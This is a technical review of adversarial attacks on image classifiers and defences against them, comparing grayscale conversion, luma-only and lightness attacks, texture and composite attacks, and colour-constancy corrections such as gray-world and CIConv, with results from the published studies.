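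ReColorAdv uses one function f for all colours, but it applies f before the image is converted to grayscale, so it can change two colours differently even if they would become the same grey. For example, the red (200, 50, 50) and the darker green (50, 126, 50) convert to the same grey. If the attack lightens reds and darkens greens, an area of both colours that would have been a flat grey to the classifier splits into two shades with an edge between them.

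This freedom is considerable on CIFAR-10, where an image has 1,024 pixels and the CIELUV grid has 16,384 points, so two pixels have to change together only if their colours are close. Laidlaw and Feizi also tried a weaker version of the attack on a colour network, in which the change in lightness could depend only on lightness, and likewise for each chroma coordinate. It left the network with 8.4% accuracy, against 4.4% for the full version. They did not run the weaker version on a grayscale network, where it would do little more than adjust the image's brightness curve. The gap between the two versions might well be larger there.

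After adversarial training, the grayscale network did worse than the colour network, which none of this explains. The most likely reason is that the bound on the attack keeps colour useful for classification. If an attacker can shift chroma only slightly, a green frog stays greenish, and a network trained to tolerate small shifts can still use the green. Converting the image to grayscale removes that clue but blocks only the part of the attack that worked through chroma. Adversarially trained networks do seem to rely on colour this way. *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022) reports that they classify CIFAR images better than ordinary networks do, and better than chance, when the only information left is the average colour.

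If that is right, the result need not carry over to attacks with no bound on hue. When an attacker can shift hue freely, colour is useless for classification, so a defender loses less by discarding it. But free shifts also change brightness more, as the 43-level change in the red pixel shows. Laidlaw and Feizi did not test their grayscale networks against free hue shifts, so their experiment doesn't show which effect would be larger.

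### An inconsistency in the bound

There is a discrepancy in how Laidlaw and Feizi describe the size of their changes. They state that the CIELUV bound of 0.06 corresponds to at most 6 units in L and 3 units in U and V. Their rescaling formulas are

c₁ = L/100, c₂ = (U + 100)/200, c₃ = (V + 100)/200

A bound of 0.06 on c₁ does give 6 units of L, but the same bound on c₂ gives 0.06 × 200 = 12 units of U, four times the stated figure, and the same goes for V. The stated aim is to allow less change in chroma than in lightness because people notice chroma changes more. The figures in the text fit that aim, but the formulas allow more change in chroma. The README of the released code, *ReColorAdv*, covers the evaluation scripts and pretrained networks but gives no bound, so only the source code or a rerun can show which figure was used in the experiments.

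The brightness allowance is 6 units on either reading, so the case against grayscale conversion still holds. If anything, a colour allowance of 12 units would strengthen it, because the attack would have succeeded even after the conversion removed most of the change the attacker was allowed to make. The number matters more for the claim that the recolouring is hard to see, and for reproducing the attack at the same strength.

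### How far the result has held up

The grayscale test used one network design and one dataset of tiny images, CIFAR-10, without reporting how much results vary between training runs. Laidlaw and Feizi also attacked an ImageNet network, but not a grayscale one. No CIFAR-10 class is defined by its colour, so the test also can't show which classes grayscale conversion would harm most under attack.

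ReColorAdv has since become a standard test. *MultiRobustBench* (2023), a benchmark for defences against several attacks at once, uses it as the colour-shift attack at 20 strengths. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues trained colour networks using WideResNet-28-10, which is much larger than ResNet-32. They trained against one type of attack, then fine-tuned on others as if each had just been discovered. Once ReColorAdv was among the attacks used in training, the networks scored between 68% and 72% under it on CIFAR-10, with the same bound of 0.06.

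Those scores are far higher than the 45.8% from 2019, but Dai and colleagues used a weaker attack, running it for 20 steps instead of 300. In 2019, cutting the steps from 300 to 100 raised the colour network's robust accuracy from 45.8% to 50.2%. Even so, colour networks have probably become harder for a grayscale defence to beat. Dai and colleagues did not include a grayscale network among their main CIFAR-10 results, so those results don't show whether the old gap persists.

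The closest thing to a replication uses a different attack. In *Foundation Model-oriented Robustness*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) altered images with VQGAN, a neural network that compresses a picture into a code and rebuilds it. Their method changes the code in up to 50 small steps, each chosen to make the classifier do worse, and stops when at least two of three large pretrained models no longer assign the picture to its original class. These models replace human judges, who would be better but slower. Many of the altered images had strongly shifted colours, so Zhang and colleagues expected a grayscale network to handle them easily. To test this, they trained a ResNet-18 with a single input channel on CIFAR-10.

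The table shows how much of its clean accuracy each network kept. Clean accuracy was 95.38% for the colour network and 93.52% for the grayscale one.

| Images altered to fool | Colour network kept | Grayscale network kept |
|---|---|---|
| The colour network | 57.79% | 66.06% |
| The grayscale network | 67.48% | 44.76% |

The grayscale network seems to have an advantage against images made to attack the colour network, but its score is the lowest of the four when the attack targets it directly. Zhang and colleagues saw some evidence in the images that the alterations had shifted from colour towards the object's shape.

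Even the apparent advantage in the first row may have nothing to do with colour. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues took images made to fool one colour ResNet and tested eight other colour networks on them, including a second ResNet with the same training. Those networks kept between 59% and 71% of their clean accuracy. The grayscale network's 66% is within that range, so it may have done well only because the images were made to fool a different network. A defender who tests grayscale conversion on images made for another classifier could easily mistake this effect for protection.

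VQGAN can change texture and shape as well as colour, so this result does not test recolouring alone. But both this and the 2019 result show that an attacker who knows about the grayscale conversion can work around it, which is the most important point in practice.

### Training on a mixture of colour and grayscale

A defender can also use grayscale images in training and still give the classifier colour images afterwards. Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2021) tried this in *A Person Re-identification Data Augmentation Method with Adversarial Defense Effect*. Person re-identification is the task of finding the same pedestrian in pictures from different cameras. A red coat helps to pick someone out, but its shade changes with the camera and the light, so a network that relies too heavily on colour will make mistakes.

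The simplest version of their method turns 5% of the training images grey. Another version turns only a random rectangle of an image grey. The fullest version adds sketches, which keep outlines and lose most of the shading. It leaves about 80% of the training images unchanged, turns 10% fully grey, replaces one or two colour channels with the grey image in 5%, and replaces one or two with the sketch in another 5%.

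This training did not reduce accuracy on unattacked images. Gong and colleagues measure Rank-1, the share of searches in which the top result shows the right person. On Market-1501, which contains images of 1,501 pedestrians from six cameras, turning 5% of the training images grey raised Rank-1 from 95.4% to 96.2%. The gain was larger on images from unfamiliar cameras. When a network was trained on another collection, DukeMTMC, and tested on Market-1501, Rank-1 rose from 58.2% to 65.0%, as one would expect if the network had learned to depend less on the colours of its training set.

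Gong and colleagues' headline defence result is a rise in Rank-1 from 0.2% to 93.3% under an attack called MS-SSIM. This rise may not be due to grayscale alone, because they also shrank each image and enlarged it again before passing it to the network, which blurs away fine noise. The table separates the effects of grayscale and resizing for a stronger setting of MS-SSIM and for a second attack called Metric Attack.

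| Defence | Rank-1 under MS-SSIM | Rank-1 under Metric Attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 56.7% |
| Resizing only | 63.5% | 68.4% |
| Resizing, with 5% grey training images | 77.4% | 77.8% |
| Resizing, with colour, grey and sketch images | 90.9% | 87.2% |

Resizing accounted for most of the improvement against MS-SSIM, but training also helped. Grey training images added 14 points against MS-SSIM and 9 against Metric Attack, and the fuller mixture added about as much again.

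But these attacks add noise rather than recolour the image. Gong and colleagues also prepared them on other networks and then transferred them to the one under test, so the attacker could not adapt to the defence. The VQGAN results show that a network can look robust to images made to attack another network and still do badly on images made to attack it directly.

Mixed training also lacks conversion's guarantee against luma-preserving changes. The network still receives all three channels, and it was trained on images without colour but not on images with the wrong colour. However, the classifier can still use colour to tell a lemon from a lime, which for many uses is more useful than protection against the narrow set of attacks that conversion blocks.

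## Do attackers switch to brightness and texture?

An attacker facing a grayscale classifier can change brightness instead of colour. Many attacks already work mostly through brightness, most clearly ordinary additive noise.

### Where ordinary adversarial noise lies

Pestana, Akhtar and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Perturbations Prevail in the Y-Channel of the YCbCr Color Space*, measured how additive noise divides between luma and chroma. They took 5,000 random ImageNet photographs and attacked three colour networks, VGG-16, ResNet50 and DenseNet121. Their simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), works out for each channel of each pixel whether a small increase would raise or lower the network's error. It then moves every value by the same amount ε in the harmful direction:

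altered image = original image + ε · sign(gradient of the error)

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind and never moves a pixel value by more than ε in total. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, so an ε of 0.01 is about 2.5 levels on the usual 0–255 scale.

Pestana and colleagues then measured the distance between the original and altered images in each channel. For VGG-16 under FGSM at 0.01, the distance was 6.30 in Y, 4.19 in Cb and 4.15 in Cr. The other networks and PGD gave similar figures, and Y had the largest distance in all 5,000 images. In RGB, the three distances were nearly equal.

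The weights in the conversion formulas explain only a little of the excess in Y. Suppose the signs in R, G and B were independent coin flips. The typical change in luma would then be

ε · √(0.299² + 0.587² + 0.114²) = 0.67ε

and the same sum with the chroma weights gives 0.62ε for Cb and 0.66ε for Cr. Random signs would therefore spread the noise almost evenly. If the three signs always agreed, the pixel would simply become lighter or darker by ε, with no change in chroma at all. The measured distances lie between these cases. They correspond to any two channels having the same sign about two times in three, if all pairs of channels agree equally often.

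That ratio is rough, and less trustworthy than the direction of the result, because the published distances aren't quite consistent. For DenseNet121, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.04 roughly quadrupled the distance in each RGB channel, from 0.26 to 1.01, as expected. The conversion from RGB to Y is linear, so the distance in Y should also have roughly quadrupled, apart from the effects of rounding and clipping, but it rose only from 6.40 to 8.10.

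An earlier experiment supports the direction. Aksoy and Temizel (2019), in *Attack Type Agnostic Perceptual Enhancement of Adversarial Images*, tried to make adversarial images look less noisy to people. They split the noise into luminance and chroma, shrank the chroma part, faded all of the noise towards the edges of the picture, and searched for the weakest attack that still fooled the network. Across three attacks and three networks, the total distance from the original fell by 22% on average.

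Some of that reduction came from the fading. In the best case, FGSM against a ResNet50, the distance fell from 40.78 to 23.95, but fading alone reduced it to 30.19. Removing all the chroma noise was not the best choice in any of the nine combinations, and for FGSM against Inception v3 any reduction in chroma noise made the result worse. Most of the useful noise against a colour network seems to be in luma, but some is in chroma.

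*Chroma Clues* (2026), a study of how to detect synthetic images, suggests why. It added noise to one channel at a time and recorded the change in LPIPS, which measures the difference between two images using the features of a pretrained network. Noise in the brightness channel changed LPIPS much more than noise in the colour channels, whether the images were in HSV, YCbCr or CIELAB (a relative of CIELUV). The paper reports the effect as "around magnitude 4 stronger", which probably means about four times as strong. The noise was not optimised to fool a network, so the result concerns what such features respond to in general.

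### Noise in luma alone

Pestana and colleagues also built versions of FGSM and PGD that change only luma. After each step, the program converts the image to YCbCr, keeps the new Y, restores the original Cb and Cr, and converts back to RGB. R, G and B each equal Y plus a term that depends only on chroma, so all three change by the same amount. The table gives the success rates for an ε of 0.002, about half a level on the 0–255 scale.

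| Network | Standard PGD | Luma-only PGD |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 69.5% | 86.0% |
| ResNet50 | 63.0% | 78.6% |
| DenseNet121 | 68.7% | 80.4% |

Standard PGD can produce every image that the luma-only attack can produce under the same cap, so with a perfect search it would do at least as well. The luma-only attack's higher success rate must therefore come from how the two attacks searched, not from any power gained by giving up chroma. The comparison also seems to understate standard PGD. Its success rate against VGG-16 at an ε of 0.01 was 93.5%, but the accuracies that Pestana and colleagues report elsewhere for the same images imply about 99%.

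The experiment does establish that luma is enough for a successful attack. All three targets used colour, so it cannot give the accuracy of a grayscale network under the same attack. But converting the images to grayscale would not weaken this noise at all. If R, G and B each change by d, luma changes by

0.299d + 0.587d + 0.114d = d

and the network receives the noise at full strength.

Pestana and colleagues used their finding to build ResUpNet, a network that cleans an image's luma and leaves its chroma untouched. In most of their tests it restored accuracy at least as well as a defence that applies a random series of image transformations, which supports the view that the harmful part of the noise is in luma. However, the attacks appear to have targeted the classifiers without the cleaning step, so the result is little evidence of how well ResUpNet would withstand an adaptive attack.

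### Changing the light in a picture

Besides adding noise, which alters each pixel separately, an attacker can change brightness in a way that looks like a change of lighting. *ALA* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) does this with a tone curve, which maps each lightness value in the original image to a new one, much like the "curves" tool in photo-editing software. The Adversarial Lightness Attack converts the image to CIELAB and leaves the two colour coordinates unchanged. It builds the curve from 64 straight segments and uses the network's gradients to adjust their slopes.

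Photo editors normally require every slope to be positive, so that lighter pixels stay lighter than darker ones. Huang and colleagues dropped this rule. They reasoned that moving or adding a lamp can reverse which parts of a scene are light and which are dark, so people tolerate such reversals. They also started the search from a random curve rather than the original picture.

Both changes made the attack stronger, but together they produced pictures that looked wrong, with large areas of a single harsh brightness. Huang and colleagues therefore kept the new lightness between the darkest and lightest values in the original picture, and penalised nearly flat pieces of the curve, which would merge neighbouring shades.

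| Version of the attack | Success against ResNet50 |
|---|---|
| Rising curve only | 84.33% |
| Curve may also fall | 94.24% |
| Curve may also fall, random start | 99.04% |
| Same, with both limits | 97.53% |

The final version, which changes only lightness, succeeded on 96.19% to 99.14% of images across four ImageNet networks. In the same test, Adversarial Color Enhancement, which uses gradients to adjust colour curves, succeeded on 95.72% to 98.92%. The comparison is fairly direct because both attacks adjust curves and both had 100 steps. Restricting the attacker to lightness did not reduce the success rate in this test.

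All of these networks used colour, but a grayscale network would probably be vulnerable too, because a curve that depends only on lightness remains almost the same kind of curve after grayscale conversion. The weaker version of ReColorAdv could do little more to a grayscale picture than apply such a curve, but the results of Huang and colleagues suggest that this can be enough to fool a network if the curve can bend far and reverse direction.

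Huang and colleagues also tried the attack on real objects. They photographed each object, computed an adversarial version with a simpler 16-piece curve, adjusted the lights to make the object look like that version, and photographed it again. The second photograph fooled ResNet50 for 80% of the 50 objects. The experiment would be more convincing with a control in which someone moved the lights at random, because some of those photographs would also have fooled the network.

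### Shadows, stripes and the importance of pattern

A tone curve treats all pixels of the same lightness alike, wherever they are. Jain, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Uniform Illumination Attack for Fooling Convolutional Neural Networks*, instead changed brightness according to position. They wrote down 12 fixed patterns, or masks, such as a gradual slope from one corner to another, a set of stripes, and a large blotch in the middle. The attack adds a multiple k of the mask to the image:

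altered image = original image + k · mask

The attacker needs no gradients and no knowledge of the network. The next table shows the share of a ResNet18's original accuracy that remained when k was −1.4, which darkens the image where the mask is positive. The shares are calculated from the published percentage changes. "Retrained" means the network was also trained on images with masks applied. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

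| Mask | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, retrained | TinyImageNet | TinyImageNet, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual slope | 91% | 95% | 67% | 88% |
| Stripes | 45% | 95% | 15% | 88% |
| Large central blotch | 33% | 56% | 10% | 37% |

At this setting, the gradual slope darkens one corner by 140 levels out of 255, yet the network kept 91% of its accuracy on CIFAR-10. The luma-only noise of Pestana and colleagues caused most images to be misclassified with changes of about half a level. The networks and images differ, but the gap is large enough to show that the pattern of a brightness change matters far more than its size. Smooth shading resembles the shading in the ordinary photographs used to train a network. Stripes add strong edges that don't belong to the object, and optimised noise disturbs the details the network relies on.

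The blotch may not be a valid attack, because it darkens the centre of the picture by about 200 levels and a person might no longer recognise the object either. Jain and colleagues say the images are still recognisable but report no test with human viewers.

Retraining worked very well against the stripes, which were among the training masks, and less well against the blotch, which was included only in a milder version. The attacker in these tests applied a fixed list of patterns and did not look for a new one after the retraining. Huang and colleagues raised ResNet50's accuracy on photographs with ordinary lightness defects from 58.93% to 62.01% by fine-tuning it on their adversarial images, but they did not report its accuracy under a fresh lightness attack either.

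### Borrowing the texture of another class

An attacker who can change an image's texture also has a lot of influence over the predicted label, because ordinary ImageNet networks tend to follow texture when it conflicts with shape.

Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, built a texture attack called tAdv. The attacker first chooses the wrong label that the network should give. From photographs of that class, the attack picks the one whose features are closest to those of the victim image, because a random source leaves visible marks. It then adjusts the victim's pixels to minimise

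α · (difference in texture) + β · (classification loss for the wrong label)

To measure texture, the attack passes both pictures through a pretrained VGG19 and records which features tend to occur together. For each pair of features in two neighbouring layers, it multiplies their responses at each position and adds up the products over the whole picture. The total is high if, say, fine lines and a certain grain often appear in the same places. It does not depend on where those places are, so the attack can copy the grain of a surface without copying the object. Bhattad and colleagues gave the texture term most of the weight, with α at 250 and β at 0.001, and stopped after a few steps to keep the picture from turning into a stylised painting.

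With white-box access, the attack made three networks give the chosen wrong label for 98% to nearly 100% of images, which came from ten quite different classes. In a separate study, people saw an altered image beside its original for three seconds and had to pick the real one. They picked the altered image 43% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Bhattad and colleagues also tested images made to fool ResNet50 on two versions of a larger network, ResNet152, one ordinary and one adversarially trained. The texture attack fooled the ordinary version on 11% to 22% of images, depending on the settings, and the adversarially trained version on 2% to 7%. Their recolouring attack, cAdv, fooled the ordinary version on 7% to 17% of images and the adversarially trained version on 10% to 19%. Adversarial training helped against the texture attack but not against recolouring. This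 fits the earlier evidence that adversarially trained networks rely less on fine texture and more on colour.

The two defences might therefore complement each other, with adversarial training against texture changes and another defence against colour changes. But the images were made for another network, and an attacker with access to the adversarially trained network would do better. The experiment did not include a grayscale network. The texture attack can change all three channels freely, and since the grain of a surface shows up mainly as small variations in brightness, most of the attack's effect would probably survive conversion to grayscale.

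### Attacks that combine several changes

A real attacker can change both colour and brightness. In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) used an attack that applies up to six changes one after another. It can shift hue by any angle, multiply saturation by 0.7 to 1.3, rotate the picture by up to 10 degrees, add or subtract up to 0.2 in brightness (51 levels), multiply contrast by 0.7 to 1.3, and add noise of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or 4/255 on ImageNet.

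Each change has its own setting, which the attack tunes with gradient steps. The order also matters, because noise computed before a hue shift may be less effective on the shifted picture than noise computed after it. The attack therefore also searches for the most damaging order, which raised its success rate by 7 to 9 points on average compared with random orders.

The table shows accuracy on ImageNet as Hsiung and colleagues allowed more changes. Both networks are ResNet50s, and the second was trained against the full mixture of changes.

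| Changes allowed | Ordinary training | Trained against the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 60.0% |
| Hue | 50.9% | 51.0% |
| Hue, saturation | 45.8% | 48.2% |
| Those and rotation | 33.4% | 44.5% |
| Those and brightness | 25.8% | 42.2% |
| Those and contrast | 21.1% | 38.9% |
| Those and noise | 0.0% | 11.8% |

Brightness and contrast changes lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by another 12 points after the attack had used hue, saturation and rotation. The table shows that a colour defence would address little of the attack, but it can't be used to rank the changes, because the effect of each depends on those applied before it.

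Grayscale conversion passes on changes in brightness and contrast in full, apart from clipping. This follows from the formula for luma, Y. If an attacker adds b to all three channels, luma becomes Y + b, and if the attacker multiplies all three by c, it becomes cY. Layers that share filters across luminance levels, which some colour-equivariant networks have, are a more relevant defence against these changes.

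Hsiung and colleagues also compared an attack that combined hue, saturation and noise with one that combined brightness, contrast and noise. This comes close to measuring what an attacker would lose by giving up colour. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet50s under each attack.

| Data and training | Hue, saturation, noise | Brightness, contrast, noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, against noise | 30.8% | 19.1% |
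| CIFAR-10, against the mixture | 39.9% | 28.9% |
| ImageNet, against noise | 13.9% | 16.2% |
| ImageNet, against the mixture | 19.2% | 18.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the brightness attack did more damage to all ten adversarially trained networks in the study. On ImageNet, the two attacks did about equal damage. These results depend on the ranges Hsiung and colleagues chose, and a narrower brightness range would have weakened that attack. With these ranges, though, an attacker who switched from hue and saturation to brightness and contrast would lose little or no effectiveness.

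Training against the mixture helped considerably but did not make the ImageNet network safe (see the 11.8% in the last row of the earlier table). An older combination of attacks had a similar effect in the 2019 ReColorAdv tests. The network trained only against noise kept about half its accuracy under recolouring alone, but its accuracy fell to 5.7% when Laidlaw and Feizi combined recolouring with additive noise and small displacements of pixels.

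### Attackers who adapt

These experiments tested none of the luma, lightness, texture or composite attacks against a network without colour. Their designers built them to change brightness or texture, but not to get around a colour defence.

Few tests have let an attack adapt to a grayscale network. ReColorAdv and the VQGAN attack of Zhang and colleagues both did well when allowed to adapt, and the VQGAN images show this adaptation most clearly. For some photographs, the attack produced visibly different pictures for the colour and grayscale networks, yet both networks gave the same wrong label.

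A more informative experiment would run a white-box lightness attack on a colour network and, separately, on a grayscale network of the same design. The grayscale network would probably do worse. A lightness attack leaves hue largely intact, so the colour network still has one reliable clue, whereas the attacker controls everything the grayscale network receives.

Recent work on robots gives this idea some indirect support. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) studies spotlight attacks on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Its defence, ChromaGuard, varies brightness, contrast, saturation and sharpness widely during training but keeps hue fixed so that the robot can still tell colours apart. On a task that depended on colour, a model trained this way succeeded in 88.8% of attempts under attack.

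Keeping hue was not enough by itself. With narrower variation in brightness and saturation, the success rate under attack was only 45.0%, although the robot still never grasped an object of the wrong colour when there was no attack.

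## Does correcting the colours before classification help?

A defender who wants to keep colour can try to undo the attacker's change before the image reaches the classifier. The methods come from photography, where white balance makes a white shirt look white in both orange candlelight and bluish shade.

### Removing a tint

Most corrections start from the von Kries model, in which a change of light multiplies each channel by its own factor, the same for every pixel:

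(R, G, B) becomes (aR, bG, cB)

Dividing by a, b and c would restore the original colours, but the program has to estimate these factors from the tinted image alone. *Cross-Camera Convolutional Color Constancy* (2020) calls the problem fundamentally under-constrained, because infinitely many combinations of true picture and tint could produce the same photograph. For example, a white wall in orange light and an orange wall in white light can produce identical pixels. Every correction method therefore has to assume something about what scenes usually look like.

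Gray-world correction assumes that the colours of a scene average out to grey, so it rescales the channels so that their means are equal. Suppose a picture has equal areas of red, green and blue, and an orange light multiplies red by 1.2 and blue by 0.7 but leaves green unchanged.

| Area | White light | Orange light | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (180, 60, 60) | (216, 60, 42) | (174, 58, 58) |
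| Green | (60, 180, 60) | (72, 180, 42) | (58, 174, 58) |
| Blue | (60, 60, 180) | (72, 60, 126) | (58, 58, 174) |
| Mean | (100, 100, 100) | (120, 100, 70) | (96.7, 96.7, 96.7) |

The three means under the orange light average 96.7, so the correction multiplies red by 96.7/120 = 0.81, green by 0.97 and blue by 1.38. This removes the tint but leaves the picture about 3% darker than the original. Always scaling the means to the same fixed level removes that difference too. The correction is then exactly invariant to any von Kries change, as long as no value reaches the limits of the pixel range, and robust accuracy against such tints equals clean accuracy.

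A hue shift of 120 degrees, by contrast, moves the red values into the green channel, the green values into the blue and the blue values into the red. The channel means move with them, so the corrected picture still has its hues turned by 120 degrees. In the example above, the means are all 100 before and after the shift, so the correction does nothing. The 2018 attack of Hosseini and Poovendran can therefore be just as effective after gray-world correction.

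The grey assumption also damages images that nobody has attacked. A close-up of lemons is mostly yellow, and gray-world correction treats the yellow as a tint and removes much of it. The classes that lose the most accuracy without colour, such as fruit, are the ones that often fill a photograph with a single colour.

Other methods make other assumptions. White-patch correction takes the highest value in each channel as the colour of the light, on the theory that some surface in the scene reflects all of it. Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Illuminant Estimation in Deep Color Constancy through Enhancing Brightness Robustness*, give a general formula that covers this whole family:

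(average of |nth derivative of the image|ᵖ)^(1/p) = k · (colour of the light)

The program applies the formula to each channel separately, usually after some blurring. With n = 0 and p = 1, the left side is the channel's mean, which gives gray-world. As p grows, the largest values dominate and the formula approaches white-patch. With n = 1, the formula uses the edges in the picture instead of the pixel values.

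Researchers score these methods by the angle between the estimated and true colours of the light, with each colour drawn as an arrow in RGB space. In a comparison by Xie and colleagues on a standard set of photographs, white-patch had a median error of 5.68 degrees, and the best neural network, before the improvement they propose, had a median error of 1.09 degrees. Networks that learn from many photographs estimate natural light better than a fixed rule such as white-patch, but they may not do so when someone is trying to mislead them.

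### What wrong white balance costs a classifier

The main study of how tints of this kind affect classifiers is *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?* (Afifi and Brown, 2019), which deals with accidental tints. A camera sometimes corrects wrongly for the colour of the light and saves a photograph with a strong tint. People tend to delete such photographs, so collections gathered from the web contain few of them and classifiers rarely train on them.

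Multiplying each colour channel by a constant can't accurately simulate a white-balance error in a finished photograph, because the camera adjusts hue, saturation and tone after applying white balance to the raw sensor values. These adjustments often use curves that treat bright and dark pixels differently. Afifi and Brown tried gray-world and similar corrections on finished photographs and found the results inadequate.

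They worked from examples instead. They had 1,797 correctly balanced photographs, each with ten wrong versions made from the same raw data (five colour temperatures, from 2,850 to 7,500 kelvin, in each of two photographic styles). For each wrong version they fitted a 3 × 9 matrix M that turns the correct colours into the wrong ones:

new (R, G, B) = M · (R, G, B, RG, RB, GB, R², G², B²)

The products and squares allow the matrix to make nonlinear colour changes that three factors cannot. To tint a new photograph, the program finds the 25 stored photographs with the most similar mix of colours, averages their matrices with more weight on the closest matches, and applies the averaged matrix.

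With this method, Afifi and Brown made ten tinted copies of nearly every ImageNet validation image, for a total of 491,010 pictures. Six networks, from AlexNet to ResNet-101, lost 10.2 to 11.2 percentage points of accuracy on them. These losses are averages over the ten tints, not losses under the worst tint for each picture.

Afifi and Brown acknowledged that simulated tints are a poor test of a correction built on the same kind of examples. To compare correction with training, they therefore collected 518 raw photographs of objects from the CIFAR-10 classes and used Adobe's raw converter, which imitates a camera's internal processing, to produce 15,098 tinted test images. The table shows the accuracy of two networks, a small one trained from scratch and an AlexNet adapted to CIFAR-10.

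| Training images | Test images | SmallNet | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Automatic white balance | 46.7% | 79.2% |
| Original | Wrong white balance | 40.4% | 73.4% |
| Original | Wrong, then corrected | 46.1% | 77.2% |
| Corrected | Wrong, then corrected | 49.2% | 78.4% |
| With simulated errors added | Wrong white balance | 49.6% | 78.8% |
| With simulated errors added | Wrong, then corrected | 48.4% | 78.7% |

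With the wrong white balance, SmallNet lost 6.3 points and AlexNet lost 5.8. Correcting only the test images, with a polynomial method designed for finished photographs, recovered 5.7 of those points for SmallNet and 3.8 for AlexNet. Correcting the training images in the same way helped further, presumably because the networks then learned from pictures with the same quirks as the test images.

Training on simulated errors, with no correction, did as well as the best correction result or slightly better. Its lead of 0.4 points is too small to mean much, since all 15,098 images come from 518 photographs. But it needed no processing at test time, and adding correction didn't help. Even ordinary random changes to the RGB channels during training did better than correcting the test images alone, bringing the two networks to 47.5% and 77.9% on the tinted images.

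Correction and training work about equally well against accidental tints, but neither result is strong evidence about recolouring attacks. The stored examples cover colour temperatures from orange to blue, and a purple horse is well outside that range, so the correction has no example of turning purple back into brown. It also uses one formula for the whole picture, so it can't undo a tint that varies from place to place.

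### Edges that don't depend on the light

A network can start from a quantity in which the light cancels, rather than estimating the light and dividing it out. In *Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation with a Physics Prior*, Lengyel, Garg and colleagues (2021) built a first layer on this principle, called CIConv (colour invariant convolution), so that networks trained on daytime photographs would work at night.

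The layer rests on the Kubelka–Munk model of how materials reflect light. At each point and each wavelength, the light that leaves a surface is

E = e · [(1 − ρ)² · R + ρ]

Here e is the light falling on the surface, R is the share of it that the material itself reflects, and ρ is the share that reflects directly off the surface as a highlight. A red material has a high R at long wavelengths and a low R elsewhere. R is more useful to a classifier than e because R is a property of the object, while e changes with the lamp and the time of day.

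As Lengyel (2024), in *On Color and Symmetries for Data Efficient Deep Learning*, explains, two simplifications make the light cancel. If surfaces are matte, ρ is zero. If the light is white and equally strong everywhere, e is a constant. The model shrinks to E = eR, and dividing the change in E from one place to the next by E itself gives

(change in E) / E = (change in eR) / (eR) = (change in R) / R

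For example, an edge might separate a surface that reflects 40% of the light from one that reflects 60%. Under a lamp of strength 100, the brightness goes from 40 to 60, a change of 20 around an average of 50. Under a lamp of strength 200, it goes from 80 to 120, a change of 40 around an average of 100. The change divided by the average is 0.4 in both cases.

CIConv computes such ratios for three quantities, which it estimates from the pixel values:

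- brightness: E = 0.06R + 0.63G + 0.27B
- roughly, red against blue: E′ = 0.30R + 0.04G − 0.35B
- roughly, red and blue against green: E″ = 0.34R − 0.60G + 0.17B

In these three formulas, R, G and B are again the channels. The layer measures how each quantity changes horizontally and vertically, divides all six changes by E, squares them and adds them up. It then takes the logarithm of the sum and rescales the result to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one over the image. The network receives a map of edge strength, with one number per pixel instead of three.

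Before measuring any change, the layer smooths the image with a bell-shaped filter whose width, σ, sets the distance over which change is measured. A narrow filter keeps fine detail but also picks up noise, and a wide one suppresses both. Lengyel and colleagues set σ = 2ˢ, which keeps σ positive, and learned s along with the rest of the network. When they also trained networks with a range of fixed widths, the learned width was best for both daytime and night pictures.

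This version of the edge map, known as W, is invariant to the strength of the light but not to its colour, because its derivation assumes white light. The same 2021 study also tested N, which is invariant to both, but W gave the best results overall. N misses edges between surfaces with little colour and seems to amplify noise in dark areas. On photographs of ten common objects, a ResNet-18 trained on daytime images scored 80.39% by day and 48.31% by night. With W in front of the network, the scores were 81.49% and 59.67%.

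### CIConv under hue shifts

W isn't designed to be invariant to the colour of the light, so accuracy with it isn't guaranteed to hold up under a hue shift, but in practice it holds up rather well. Lengyel and colleagues included CIConv with W as a comparison in their 2023 study of colour-equivariant networks. They measured accuracy on the original test images and on recoloured ones, averaging the recoloured results over hue shifts around the whole colour circle.

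| Dataset | Ordinary network, original | CIConv, original | Ordinary network, hue-shifted | CIConv, hue-shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 69.71% | 65.81% | 54.72% | 64.62% |
| Stanford Cars | 76.54% | 79.52% | 55.59% | 78.71% |
| Flowers-102 | 66.79% | 68.71% | 13.41% | 59.03% |
| Oxford Pets | 69.87% | 61.53% | 37.56% | 60.54% |
| STL-10 | 83.80% | 80.71% | 67.60% | 79.92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.69% | 75.26% | 85.26% | 74.88% |
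| CIFAR-100 | 71.28% | 38.81% | 47.01% | 37.09% |

On the original ImageNet images, CIConv scored 3.9 points lower than an ordinary network, but hue shifts lowered its score by only 1.2 points, compared with 15 for the ordinary network. An ordinary network trained with colour jitter did better than CIConv on both sets of images, scoring 69.37% on the originals and 67.10% on the shifted ones.

CIConv is probably stable because it adds the squares of brightness edges and colour edges. A hue shift changes how much each contributes but rarely removes the edge. For example, a red object (200, 50, 50) on a grey background of 100 has an edge strength of 1.07 before the logarithm, if the two colours are compared directly without smoothing. The strength is 0.82 if a hue shift turns the object green and 0.66 if it turns it blue, so the edge stays clear although its strength changes. In a grayscale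 copy, by contrast, the object is 5 levels darker than the background when red, 38 levels lighter when green and 33 levels darker when blue.

Flowers are the exception, with a loss of nearly 10 points. The loss disappeared when the network also trained with colour jitter (75.05% on the original images and 75.66% on the shifted ones), so the remaining differences in edge strength apparently carried some colour information that the network had learned to use.

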